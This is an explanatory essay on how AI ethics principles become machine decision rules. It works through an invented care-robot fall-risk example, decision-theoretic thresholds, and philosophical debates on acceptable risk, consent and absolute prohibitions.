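# Turning AI ethics principles into decision rules with machine-learned risk predictors

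## From an ethics principle to a rule a machine can run

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build ethical constraints or ethical reasoning into machines. It works largely from principles, which are general statements such as "do no harm" or "respect autonomy" that name a value but don't specify an action. A machine needs something narrower, a decision rule, which is a computable instruction that maps a described situation to an action, a refusal or a referral to a person. People in the field call turning a principle into such a rule "operationalising" the principle. This often involves using a machine-learned model to estimate something the rule depends on but nobody can look up, such as the chance that a particular person will get hurt in the next hour.

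Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published AI ethics principles, and noted that many had converged on lists close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Computer scientists also use "principle" in a second sense. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reserve the word for rules that follow from a philosophical theory, such as the utilitarian instruction to maximise overall well-being, and call themes like fairness and transparency "AI keystones". Avoiding harm appears on both lists, and principles in either sense are too general for a machine to run.

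Ethics principles are hard to turn into rules partly because they are vague, which longer definitions could fix. The harder problem, on Mittelstadt's account, is that words like "fairness" and "dignity" are what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally hold conflicting views of what they mean. Each view leads to different requirements in practice, so the disagreement is hidden when people sign a principle and appears when someone tries to apply it. An engineer also cannot deduce a requirement from a principle alone. The deduction needs facts about the technology, the setting and the local norms, and at each stage somebody has to make a further value decision. Agreement on the principle therefore does not guarantee agreement on the rule, and each stage needs its own justification. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017),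 writing about engineering in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, similarly conclude that a programmer can implement an abstract term only in a reduced form, by fixing one interpretation and dropping the others.

### A care robot and an 8% risk

This case and its numbers are invented. A care robot monitors an 81-year-old woman on a rehabilitation ward. She is clear-headed, wants to walk to the window by herself, and has told the robot not to call anyone. Its software estimates an 8% chance that she will fall within the hour. The ward's principles are "do no harm" and "respect autonomy". Should the robot call a nurse?

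Someone first has to define the value at stake and say whose it is. Harm might mean only injury, or it might also include fear, humiliation and the strength the patient loses by staying in her chair. It might include harm to the man in the next room, whom the nurse leaves to come to her. Respecting autonomy might mean following the wish she voiced a minute ago or the care plan she signed on Monday. These are ethical choices, which research on the effects of falls can inform but not settle. Woodgate and Ajmeri argue more generally that designers need a definition of "the good" before they can use any principle in a machine's reasoning.

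The designers next choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing the principle is about. Suppose they pick "a fall entered in the ward's incident log within 60 minutes". Logged falls won't match real injuries exactly, because the log misses falls nobody saw and records a soft landing on the bed the same way as a broken hip. It also doesn't record humiliation, so the calculation leaves that out unless someone adds it by hand. The size of the mismatch can be measured, but whether it is tolerable is an ethical question. The designers also choose the length of the time window, which affects how safe the same woman looks. If her risk stayed at 8% in each of twelve hours, and the hours were independent, her chance of at least one fall over the twelve hours would be about 63%.

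Training the predictor is the mostly empirical step. The model learns from the records of past patients to estimate the probability that a patient will fall in a given hour. Anyone with the records can check its calibration by confirming that about eight of every hundred patient-hours it marks at 8% contain a fall. If the base rate is 0.5% of all patient-hours, a patient marked at 8% has sixteen times the average risk. But the records come from a ward where nurses were already going to people who looked unsteady, so the 8% is a forecast under that pattern of care. The risk if nobody came might be a good deal higher.

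Somebody then sets the threshold, the predicted risk at which the robot's action changes. If the model predicts an 8% risk of a fall, the robot calls at a threshold of 5% but leaves her alone at 10%. If it calls in every patient-hour marked 8%, about 92 in a hundred calls will be false positives, made when no fall was coming. If it stays silent, it will miss about eight falls per hundred patient-hours (false negatives). The hospital's data can show how many calls a night each threshold would produce, but deciding how many unwanted visits are worth accepting to prevent one fall requires a value judgment, and ethical theories differ on it.

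Finally, the designers choose what the robot does. It could call the nurse, ask the woman again, switch on a light, or roll along beside her. Whether any of these lowers the risk is an empirical question. If the nurse needs six minutes and the woman is already on her feet, a call overrides her wish and prevents very little. Choosing among the actions that do help is again an ethical question, since some intrude on her more than others. Designers can easily skip this step, because a high number on a screen looks like an instruction. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) observed in *From What to How* that machine learning developers tend to assume a prediction is a decision, and that few researchers had studied how people get from one to the other. A more accurate model would improve the 8% estimate but would not change the other steps.

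### Three jobs for a learned model

The fall model is an outcome predictor, meaning it estimates how likely an event is. A well-known example is COMPAS, which American courts and parole authorities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Morley and colleagues cite it as a warning because Dressel and Farid found its predictions no more accurate or fair than those of people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. That comparison was possible because reoffending, like falling, either appears in the records or doesn't.

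A judgement predictor estimates what people would say is right or wrong in a case. Charisi and colleagues describe an early system close to this type, which Anderson and Anderson published in 2014. Each training case pairs two actions, one of them marked as the more ethical. Integers record how far each action involves features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, with positive values for presence and negative values for absence. The program then derives a rule for preferring one action over another, using inductive logic programming, a technique for learning general rules from examples. A judgement predictor for the ward might take a description of the scene and estimate that 70% of nurses would call. This does not avoid the need to define harm and set a threshold, because the nurses who supplied the verdicts made both choices, each in their own way and without writing them down.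 Such a model can be checked only against more verdicts, and it can match its respondents perfectly on a question that they get wrong.

The condition classifier decides whether the condition of a written rule holds in the present case. Suppose the ward's rule is "if the patient is confused, call the nurse whatever she says". Someone has to judge whether she is confused, or a model could do so from her speech. The agent that Dennis and co-workers described in 2016 could use a classifier in a similar way. It ranks its ethical principles but relies on outside components to identify which principles each possible action bears on, and a trained classifier could be one of those components. This job probably carries the most power of the three, because once the model has marked the patient as confused, her refusal no longer counts.

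### Who writes the rule

So far people have written the rule and a model has supplied an input, but other arrangements are possible. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) classifies ethical machines with a scheme from Allen, Smit and Wallach. In a top-down approach, people translate existing ethical knowledge into instructions, which the machine applies. Its behaviour is predictable, but the translators may lose or distort some of that knowledge because it is rarely precise enough for concrete cases. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns how to act from labelled examples. Nobody has to spell out the ethics, but the machine may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its training data.

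Hybrid approaches combine the two, though writers define the combination differently. Charisi and colleagues mean a machine that starts with rules or values and then modifies them. Woodgate and Ajmeri require only that observation of the context supplement rules imposed from above. The care robot is a hybrid under Woodgate and Ajmeri's looser definition because a learned model feeds a written rule, but it is top-down under the stricter one because nothing the robot observes changes its threshold.

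Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers that described 48 such machines in enough detail to build. Most were top-down, a little under a quarter were hybrid, and only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning techniques. About three in four machines needed a user to prepare the input by hand, turning a messy situation into variables before the machine began. On a real ward, a condition classifier would have to do that work.

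More than half of the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, consisting of a few example scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. Of the rest, about half tested the machine against some standard and half gave a formal proof. As of 2020, the field had no benchmarks, few data sets and no consensus on the correct output.

Testing a machine's ethical decisions is hard because it requires right answers to compare them with, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find no good source of these. Public opinion can be nearly unanimous and still wrong, as it once was in many places about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree on basic questions. The law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, including most lies. A formal proof can show that the machine meets its specification, but not that the specification is good. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that this matters less in ordinary settings,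 where people mostly agree on what decent behaviour is. That is fair for a robot that must not shout at patients, but it helps less when a clear-headed woman facing an 8% risk refuses, because two good nurses could easily disagree about what to do.

### When principles conflict

On the ward, "do no harm" is a reason for the call and "respect autonomy" is a reason against it. Mittelstadt points out that there is no universally accepted hierarchy of principles to settle such cases, so the designers have to supply a method.

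Designers can rank the principles. The 2016 agent by Dennis and co-workers uses an "ethical policy", a complete ordering of abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Once outside components have labelled each possible action with the principles it would violate, the agent picks the least unethical action under that ordering. This method is clear and easy to inspect, but it fits badly with probabilities. If avoiding harm strictly outranks autonomy, and any risk of a fall counts as harm, the robot must call at a 0.1% risk just as it must at 80%, and the woman's wishes matter only when the risk is exactly equal either way. The obvious fix is to declare that risks below some level do not count as harm, but this reintroduces the threshold.

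The ranking can also depend on circumstances. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, borrow the "conditional precedence relation" from Robert Alexy's theory of constitutional rights, in which the conditions determine which of two principles prevails. For the robot, avoiding harm might prevail when the patient is confused, and autonomy when she is not. This is close to the "unless" clauses in some rule engines. It seems a sensible way to write the rule, but the decision then depends on whatever is used to determine whether she is confused.

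Alternatively, the designers can weigh the principles in a sum. Suppose a fall counts as 100 units of harm and an unwanted call as 5 (both numbers are invented, like the rest of the case). A call that was certain to prevent the fall would avert an expected 8 units of harm and cause 5, so the robot calls. If the nurse arrives in time in only half of the cases, the call averts 4 units and still causes 5, so the robot does not call. Unlike a strict ranking, the sum can take account of evidence about how often calls prevent falls. But the designers must decide how bad it is to be overruled in one's own room compared with breaking a hip. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that different measures of utility can give different answers, and that simply adding utilities may be inappropriate even when every consequence has one.

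A limit rules out an action no matter how well the action scores. Charisi and colleagues give the example of Arkin's "ethical governor", which constrains a system's choices by rules that its designers derive from an ethical theory. The ward could forbid the robot to hold the woman down or block her way, however high the predicted risk. Limits on acts are fairly easy to state. Limits on risks are harder, since no patient has a fall risk of zero and somebody must again choose a number. Two limits can also leave no permitted action. If calling and leaving her alone are the only options here, "never override a competent refusal" rules out the first and "never leave a patient alone above 5%" rules out the second. The designers then need a fallback, presumably a referral to a person, which is what she refused.

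Designers can mix these methods. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, about a quarter of the proposals drew on more than one classical ethical theory, and roughly half of those ranked the theories, usually with rules above outcomes. A machine built this way might follow its duties when they are clear and maximise utility when they conflict.

### The dispute over principles

All of this takes judgement, and Mittelstadt's argument that principles cannot guarantee ethical AI is mostly about who exercises it. He thinks principles have influenced medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests, while developers in private companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals forced changes to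 its codes; the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. It has tested ways of putting principles into daily practice through ethics committees, institutional policies and precedents. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licence to practise, whereas most software developers don't have a licence.

Some of his evidence concerns codes of conduct. A study of software professionals and students found that the Association for Computing Machinery's ethics code had little effect on their decisions. A meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on professional behaviour, and that codes had an effect only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This evidence suggests that principles do little by themselves, as his title claims, but not that they are useless.

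The care robot works in a hospital, where the nurse has all four things on Mittelstadt's list. But if the robot's vendor sets the threshold, the vendor takes over a decision from someone who owes the patient a duty, without owing that duty itself. Mittelstadt describes this as displacing the risks of licensed professions onto AI, and he proposes, among other things, that governments consider licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

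The replies mostly accept the diagnosis and try to supply the missing methods. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges that critics find AI principles vague and weak on accountability, but proposes that an organisation's internal auditors check a model against the organisation's declared principles before deployment. Morley and colleagues, more ambitiously, broke five principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability) into requirements for a system. Autonomy, for instance, became users' ability to make informed decisions and some form of human oversight. They crossed the principles with seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after launch, and searched 425 sources for tools to fill the grid. The tools were spread unevenly, with the largest cluster at the testing stage, made up of tools that explain a model's output after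 the fact. The vast majority of tools came with too little guidance for developers to use them. Although the study was a rebuttal of Mittelstadt, these findings are some of the better evidence for his point about methods.

Taddeo and colleagues go further and propose an independent board as well as a method. They write about defence, using the principles that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in 2022 as their example. (The British defence research programme funded the work, and Taddeo sits on the ministry's ethics advisory board.) The board would include technical, legal and ethical experts, along with representatives of the defence institution, civil society, non-governmental organisations and technology suppliers. It would first decide how finely to divide a system's life cycle so that it examines every stage where ethical risks arise. It would then read each principle for its purpose,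 much as a court reads a constitution, and extract requirements for each stage. For example, a project could not leave procurement without an analysis of its ethical risks and a plan to mitigate them. Last, the board would decide how to balance the principles, partly by setting tolerance thresholds, with less leeway for weapons than for logistics. The board is meant to prevent what they call ethics devolution, where an institution leaves value decisions to employees who lack the expertise or resources to make them.

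That directly answers Mittelstadt's complaint that developers specify contested concepts as they see fit, but it is still only a proposal. The sample requirements are hypothetical, because no such board produced them, and Taddeo and colleagues call their methodology necessary but insufficient without training, enforcement and a supportive institutional culture. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, give another reason to doubt that any board could specify all the requirements in advance. They argue that nobody can completely specify the goals, side effects and ethical constraints of a system that acts with some autonomy, so validation and monitoring have to continue after deployment.

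The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Mittelstadt denies that principles give a guarantee, and none of the replies offers one. The replies instead propose a division of labour. On the ward, a board that included nurses and patients could choose between 5% and 10%, so that the vendor did not pick the number alone. The board could write down its reasons and revise the number when complaints came in, though the number might still be wrong.

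## How ethical theories set the acceptable level of risk

A board choosing between a 5% and a 10% threshold for the care robot needs a way to turn a probability into a decision. In the usual method, which comes from decision theory, the board rates how bad each kind of mistake would be, multiplies each rating by the mistake's probability, and has the robot take the action with the lower total, or expected loss. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, generally accept this method. Many other moral philosophers reject or want to restrict it, and their alternatives would make the robot behave differently.

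### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the predicted probability that the patient falls, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. A call when no fall was coming costs C_FP (the cost of a false positive), and silence before a fall costs C_FN (the cost of a false negative). Calling then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal when p reaches

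t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and above that level the robot should call.

Suppose one ward decides that missing a fall is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary call. If the harms are set at 19 and 1, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. At a predicted risk of 8%, the expected harm is 0.92 from calling and 1.52 from staying silent, so the robot calls. A second ward decides that missing a fall is only 9 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 10%. At the same predicted risk, the expected harm from staying silent is now 0.72, still compared with 0.92 from calling, so the robot doesn't call. The wards differ only in their values, and a better predictor couldn't settle which ward is right.

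The threshold depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, so that ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. A ward with a threshold of 1% is treating a missed fall as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not its staff intended to. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50% is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

The ratio also depends on how often a call prevents the fall, so it isn't purely ethical. With the earlier harm scores of 100 for a fall and 5 for an unwanted call, the formula gives a threshold of 5% if calls always work and 10% if they work half the time. So the two wards might share all their values and set different thresholds only because the nurse on one ward has farther to walk and prevents fewer falls. A board should probably find out whether its disagreement is about values or about how often calls work before arguing about values.

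The board can use a predicted probability to settle some cases even when its members can't agree on a ratio. If every member thinks a missed fall is between 5 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, their thresholds run from about 2% to about 17%. They would all have the robot call at 20% and stay silent at 1%, but the patient at 8% is in the disputed range. A better predictor might help by showing that some patients at 8% are really at 1% and others at 30%, leaving fewer cases to argue about, but the board would still have to decide the rest.

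Expected cost also gives sensible answers where simpler rules fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can give her patient drug A, which will very likely relieve his minor skin complaint without curing it. She also has drugs B and C, one of which would cure him completely and the other kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Jill plainly ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug, and any rival to expected cost has to give the same answer. Expected cost favors A because it weights each outcome by its probability, and an even chance of death far outweighs the difference between relief and a cure.

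### Who bears the risk

Standard risk-benefit analysis adds up harms without recording who bears them. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, argues that this leaves out consent, voluntariness and justice, which are much of what people care about when they object to a risk. A risk that a woman takes for her own sake counts the same as an equal risk that a company imposes on her for its profit. In everyday morality, we don't normally let someone inflict even a small loss on an unwilling person just because a third person would gain more.

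Hansson therefore starts from each person's prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that strong enough reasons can override. It has to be overridden often, since social life would stop if nobody could drive past a pedestrian or light a stove. One test from negligence law is whether an average person would take the precaution if she bore all the costs and received all the benefits. Hansson finds this too lax, because it lets people impose on a cautious person any risk an average person would accept. His own condition is reciprocity, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, as when people accept the risks of each other's driving.

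The woman's walk to the window is her own risk, so the right Hansson describes gives the robot no reason to stop her. That right matters more for the man in the next room, whose nurse is gone for several minutes whenever the robot calls for help. The exchange is fair if the robot would do the same for him, but if he is bedridden and can't fall, he bears a risk for a system that does nothing for him. The total harm could be the same in both cases, and the formula would then give the same threshold.

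Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a similar gap. Suppose one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad whoever suffers it. Expected utility, the same calculation with values in place of costs, gives the same score to picking a victim and to tossing a fair coin. But most people would think the coin fairer, because it gives each person an even chance.

A defender of expected cost can answer that the designers should include consent and fairness in the costs. The first ward could keep C_FN at 19 and set C_FP at 1 for patients who have agreed to monitoring and at 5 for those who have refused it. The thresholds would then be 5% and about 21%, and the robot would respect a refusal at a predicted risk of 8%. But a cost in a sum is weaker than a right, since a large enough benefit to other people will always outweigh it. Much of the disagreement between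 consequentialists and their critics is about whether that is a defect.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also keeps people separate, but in a different way. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that, on this theory, right actions are those we could justify to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about when to apply this test. Ex ante contractualists apply it beforehand, weighing each patient's 8% chance of falling against her freedom to walk. Ex post contractualists apply it after the outcome is known. On a large enough ward, somebody will have broken a hip, and the fact that her risk was 8% does much less to answer her complaint about the injury. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post test as a viable option, while accepting that it seems to forbid a range of useful activities that most people think are fine.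 The ex post test would probably lower the robot's threshold to well below 5%.

### Small risks that add up

Duty-based (deontological) theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best results. They are easiest to apply when the outcome of an act is known. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that most people would condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but accept a chance of 1 in 1 billion. The natural compromise is to forbid acts whose chance of killing someone exceeds some limit, because a duty never to risk killing anyone would rule out all driving, and a duty that applied only when death was certain would rule out almost nothing.

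Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a problem with such limits. Tarsney describes their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory tells you to kill culpable attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

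Suppose a theory sets the limit on the risk of killing an innocent person at 5%, and each of two skiers has an independent 3% chance of being innocent. Each shot is within the limit, so the theory requires you to fire it. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or 5.91%, so the theory also forbids shooting both. If one bullet could hit both skiers, you might have to use two, because the single shot would exceed the limit. Lowering the limit doesn't help, since enough small risks will add up to more than any limit.

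The same problem arises when risk accumulates over time. Suppose a robot on a hospital ward may not leave a patient alone if her risk is above 5%, and her risk is a steady 3% an hour. Each hour is within the limit, but the combined risk over two independent hours is 5.91%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the problem disappears if the duty depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 3% chance that he is the innocent victim, but not on the other's behalf. Nobody can therefore object to the combined risk of 5.91%, so you may shoot both. This seems right for risks to different people, but it doesn't solve the problem for the patient, who bears the 3% risk in both hours and can object to the total.

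Tarsney replies that deontologists should judge each choice separately. Shooting two skiers counts as two choices, even if you use one bullet, as long as you could have shot each skier alone. If the only available shot would kill both, you face a single choice with a 5.91% risk and may not fire, although you would have been allowed to kill the same two people if you could have aimed at them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that anyone who holds absolute prohibitions has to accept implications that are at least as bad.

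One argument holds that an absolute prohibition on knowingly killing innocent people is inconsistent with permitting small risks of killing them. Suppose you may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people for certain. Then a thousand people may each do the same. If they may, it is hard to see why one person may not take the same risk a thousand times in her life, or take all thousand risks at once by pressing a thousand buttons. It is also hard to see why she may not press a single master button with the same effect, whether or not the other buttons exist. She would then have about a 99.996% chance of killing at least one innocent person. In the last two steps, somebody links the risks so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and she learns their names. If none of these steps makes a moral difference, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save ten thousand,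 which an absolute prohibition would forbid.

The absolutist has to stop somewhere, and stopping early means giving each person a lifetime "moral risk budget", so that she may not take a risk her neighbour may take, because she has already taken too many. Tarsney finds this implausible, and it is for people, but it is less strange for a fleet of robots, since the manufacturer can count the risks they take. Still, a patient's treatment in December would depend on how many patients the robots had left alone since January. Tarsney would stop at the point where the separate buttons disappear.

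### Where a limit could come from

A limit on risk also seems arbitrary. It is hard to believe that an act is permissible if it has a 27% chance of breaking a promise but forbidden if the chance is 28%. Jackson and Smith (2016) raise this objection too in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*.

Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to compare risky options. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give an even chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2, so there is no good reason to choose the first.

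Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a match. If you treat promises as absolute, keeping one is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If you never promised, going to the match is better than painting. Painting dominates the match exactly when the chance that you promised is at least 50%. Below that, neither option dominates, because the match gives you a better chance of an outcome at least as good as going to the match without having promised. The 50% threshold follows from the ranking of the outcomes, so nobody has to choose it.

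A 50% limit is far too high for serious harms. A judge shouldn't convict just because the chance that the defendant is innocent is only 49%. The limit also doesn't help a ward choose between limits of 5% and 10%. Tarsney presents dominance as a minimum that leaves room for stricter duties, and concedes that making the limit depend on how serious the violation is brings the theory closer again to expected value.

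Another proposal is to ignore risks that are small enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this discounting and notes that it lets absolutist theories give guidance in risky situations. One objection is partition sensitivity, meaning that the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 3% chance of a fall looks too large to ignore, but a designer could describe it as thirty ways of falling with a 0.1% chance each, and ignore each one. Discounting also requires someone to choose the threshold.

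The board might also be unsure which moral theory is right. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, notes that the literature on acceptable risk has neglected this possibility. He considers a popular procedure called maximising expected choiceworthiness, which scores each action under each theory and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be true. But absolute prohibitions don't fit easily on a numerical scale. If breaking one counts as infinitely bad, as in one of the models Tarsney discusses, even a tiny credence in the prohibition outweighs everything else in the sum. If it counts as finitely bad, the prohibition is no longer absolute, and somebody has to choose the number.

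### One patient or all of them

Whoever sets the threshold for a fleet of robots has something like Tarsney's master button, because one setting decides thousands of cases. Thoma argues that this creates a "moral proxy problem". These robots aren't morally responsible for what they do, so they act on behalf of some person or group, and it often isn't clear which. They might act for what Thoma calls low-level agents, such as the patient or the nurse whom the robot replaces, or for high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who control many machines at once.

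Thoma uses the example of a rescue centre to show that the two perspectives lead to different rules. The centre can send its only team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second accident has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives saved against 1. Many people would still choose the first, and this caution seems neither irrational nor immoral. Such caution is even easier to sympathise with if the chance of saving three is 34%, although the gamble still has the higher expected value, at 1.02 lives against 1.

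Now suppose a designer must set one rule for a hundred independent cases. Always choosing the safe option saves a hundred people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than a hundred. Refusing the gamble now looks unreasonable. Thoma gives a driving case with the same structure. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Some careful drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with roughly a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

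The threshold formula is risk-neutral, meaning that it weights each harm only by its probability. It therefore suits the robot's designer but can give the wrong answer for a nurse at the bedside. Suppose a needless call does 1 unit of harm and wrongly staying silent does 9, which sets the threshold at 10%, and the predicted risk is 8%. A cautious nurse with one patient might give the worst outcome 50% more weight, treating the 8% as 12%. She would then count the harm of silence as 9 × 0.12, or 1.08, and would call, because calling can do at most 1 unit of harm. Over a thousand independent patient-hours at 8%, the hospital expects 920 units of harm if the robot always calls and 720 if it always stays silent, with about a 1% chance that silence turns out worse. The hospital should therefore tell the robot to stay silent, even though it agrees with the nurse about the risk and about how bad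 each mistake is.

Both perspectives have drawbacks. A machine that acts for users could have adjustable risk settings, which would respect reasonable disagreement about how cautious to be. Users are also closer to the harm and may feel responsible for a choice they would never have made. But a fleet of cautious machines will almost certainly do worse overall. A machine that acts for the designer avoids this problem, but it will sometimes do what even a thoughtful person on the spot would reject. It also gives companies or governments control in areas where individuals used to decide for themselves. Thoma doesn't choose between the two perspectives in general, but designers have to choose one for each kind of machine, even if they say that everyone shares the responsibility.

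The case for the designer's perspective depends heavily on Thoma's assumption that the outcomes of different decisions are independent. Suppose all hundred rescue decisions depended on a single forecast that was right for all of them or wrong for all of them. Gambling would then save either 300 people or nobody, with even odds, and repetition would not reduce the risk. Robots that share one learned model may well make the same mistakes on similar patients. A designer who relies on many decisions to reduce risk would need evidence that the errors average out.

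Hansson accepts the same argument where the numbers are large and the aim is to reduce a total, but rejects it for unique or very rare events. If a country that wants fewer road deaths expects 300 a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without them, that is a strong argument for making belts compulsory. Using a fall-monitoring robot in a large hospital seems closer to the seat belt case, at least if the patients have agreed that the total is what matters.

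### Looking back from each outcome

Hansson also objects that expected utility looks much less satisfactory once something has gone wrong. After a fatal accident, companies seldom say that the death was an expected part of a policy that was beneficial overall. They usually say that they should have done more or that somebody else was to blame. This is evidence about what people are willing to defend in public, and a consequentialist could reply that companies should be more willing to defend such policies. But these reactions lead Hansson to a different way of making decisions.

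In hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker imagines each way things could turn out and asks whether, looking back from there, her choice would be defensible. She judges it by her present values and only the information she has now. This is different from trying to avoid regret. A factory owner who installs a fire alarm and never has a fire can still defend the purchase. If there is a fire, he may wish he had also bought an expensive sprinkler system, but he can defend his decision because a fire was unlikely and the money had other uses. Hansson advises finding the outcomes in which each choice would be hardest to defend, then taking a choice that is acceptable from all of them. If no such choice exists, the decision-maker should take the one that is most defensible in the outcome where it is hardest to defend.

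Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. It works as follows:

1. People list the available actions and, for each action, the branches, which are the sequences of events that could follow, with their probabilities. They also supply utilities for some events and a list of forbidden ones.
2. For each branch, the program generates a default argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there.
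3. The program compares each branch with every branch of the other actions, and asks two "critical questions". Did this branch do worse on some moral principle? And did the action behind it also have the worse prospects on that principle from the start?
4. If both answers are yes, the argument for that branch fails. If the branch did worse but the action had the better prospects, the decision-maker was merely unlucky, and the argument stands.
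5. The program picks an action whose arguments all stand. If there is none, it adds up the probabilities of each action's surviving branches and picks the action with the highest total.

Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with Hansson's example of a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. The program tosses the coin, because someone who loses the toss can say that she had a good chance of something far better than an apple, while someone who took the apple has no such answer to the person who won the holiday.

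Kolker and colleagues use a university library system as their test case. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system can see that all the other students borrowed the same book. It must decide whether to recommend the book, which would mean using the other students' data. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the student uses the book and a 5% chance that the others find out. Using the book raises her chance of passing from 30% to 70%. Kolker and colleagues ran the program with five sets of values. The expected utilities below follow from their probabilities.

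| What counts | Recommend | Ignore | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out, as immeasurably more important than passing | −0.05, then 0.54 | 0, then 0.30 | Ignore |
| Passing (+1), with a ban on misusing data | 0.54, but forbidden | 0.30 | Ignore |

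In the last run, neither action was fully acceptable. Recommending the book broke the ban in every case, so it scored 0. Ignoring the book was open to criticism in the 70% of cases where the student failed, so it won with a score of 0.3.

In the first three runs, the program chose the action with the highest expected utility, as it always will when there is a single scale of utility. That action can always be defended against objections by pointing to its better prospects. Every other action has at least one branch that turns out worse than that action's best branch, and it can't be defended in this way. For the care robot, losses of 1 and 9 would give silence at 8% and losses of 1 and 19 would give a call, as before. The program departs from expected utility only when people add a prohibition or a second, more important class of values, and those additions bring back the problems of duties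 and rankings.

If the ward forbids overriding a competent refusal, calling always breaks the rule and scores 0. Staying silent scores at least the probability that the patient doesn't fall, so the robot stays silent even when the risk of a fall is 99%. Ranking injury strictly above the patient's wishes has the opposite effect, and even a tiny risk triggers a call. Kolker and colleagues recognise that any strict ranking has this difficulty. In their example, an agent would give up a lifetime of daily apples for a minute chance of a holiday.

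The program's fallback also differs from Hansson's in that it considers only how likely an action is to end in an unacceptable branch, not how unacceptable that branch is. It would score an action with a 10% chance of something monstrous at 0.9 and one with a 20% chance of something mildly wrong at 0.8, so it would choose the first. Hansson's rule compares the worst verdicts, so it would favour the second. His version seems better here, but it needs a person or a machine to grade how indefensible each outcome is.

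The test used only one invented scenario, and Kolker and colleagues supplied its branches, probabilities and utilities by hand. They leave using a planner to find the branches to future work, and warn that searching them may take too much computing. The program also doesn't handle uncertainty about the utilities, and combining incompatible theories can produce what they call "worst of both worlds" solutions. Its main advantage is probably that it can explain its decisions. It can report that a patient's fall was a possible outcome of staying silent, and why silence still had the better prospects, which is more useful to her family than a threshold.

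The program accepts words as well as exact probabilities, using a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports. On that scale "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 points. That range covers 5%, 8% and 10%, so a ward that described its risks in these words couldn't tell its two candidate thresholds apart. Hansson argues that a doctor with solid evidence that one drug cures 80% of patients and another 70% is normally obliged to prescribe the first, but has more freedom to choose if the figures are uncertain. By the same reasoning, if the robot's 8% could easily be 4% or 15%, the ward has less reason to overrule the patient, and also less reason to be confident in leaving her alone.

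## What mathematics says about the limits of risk predictors

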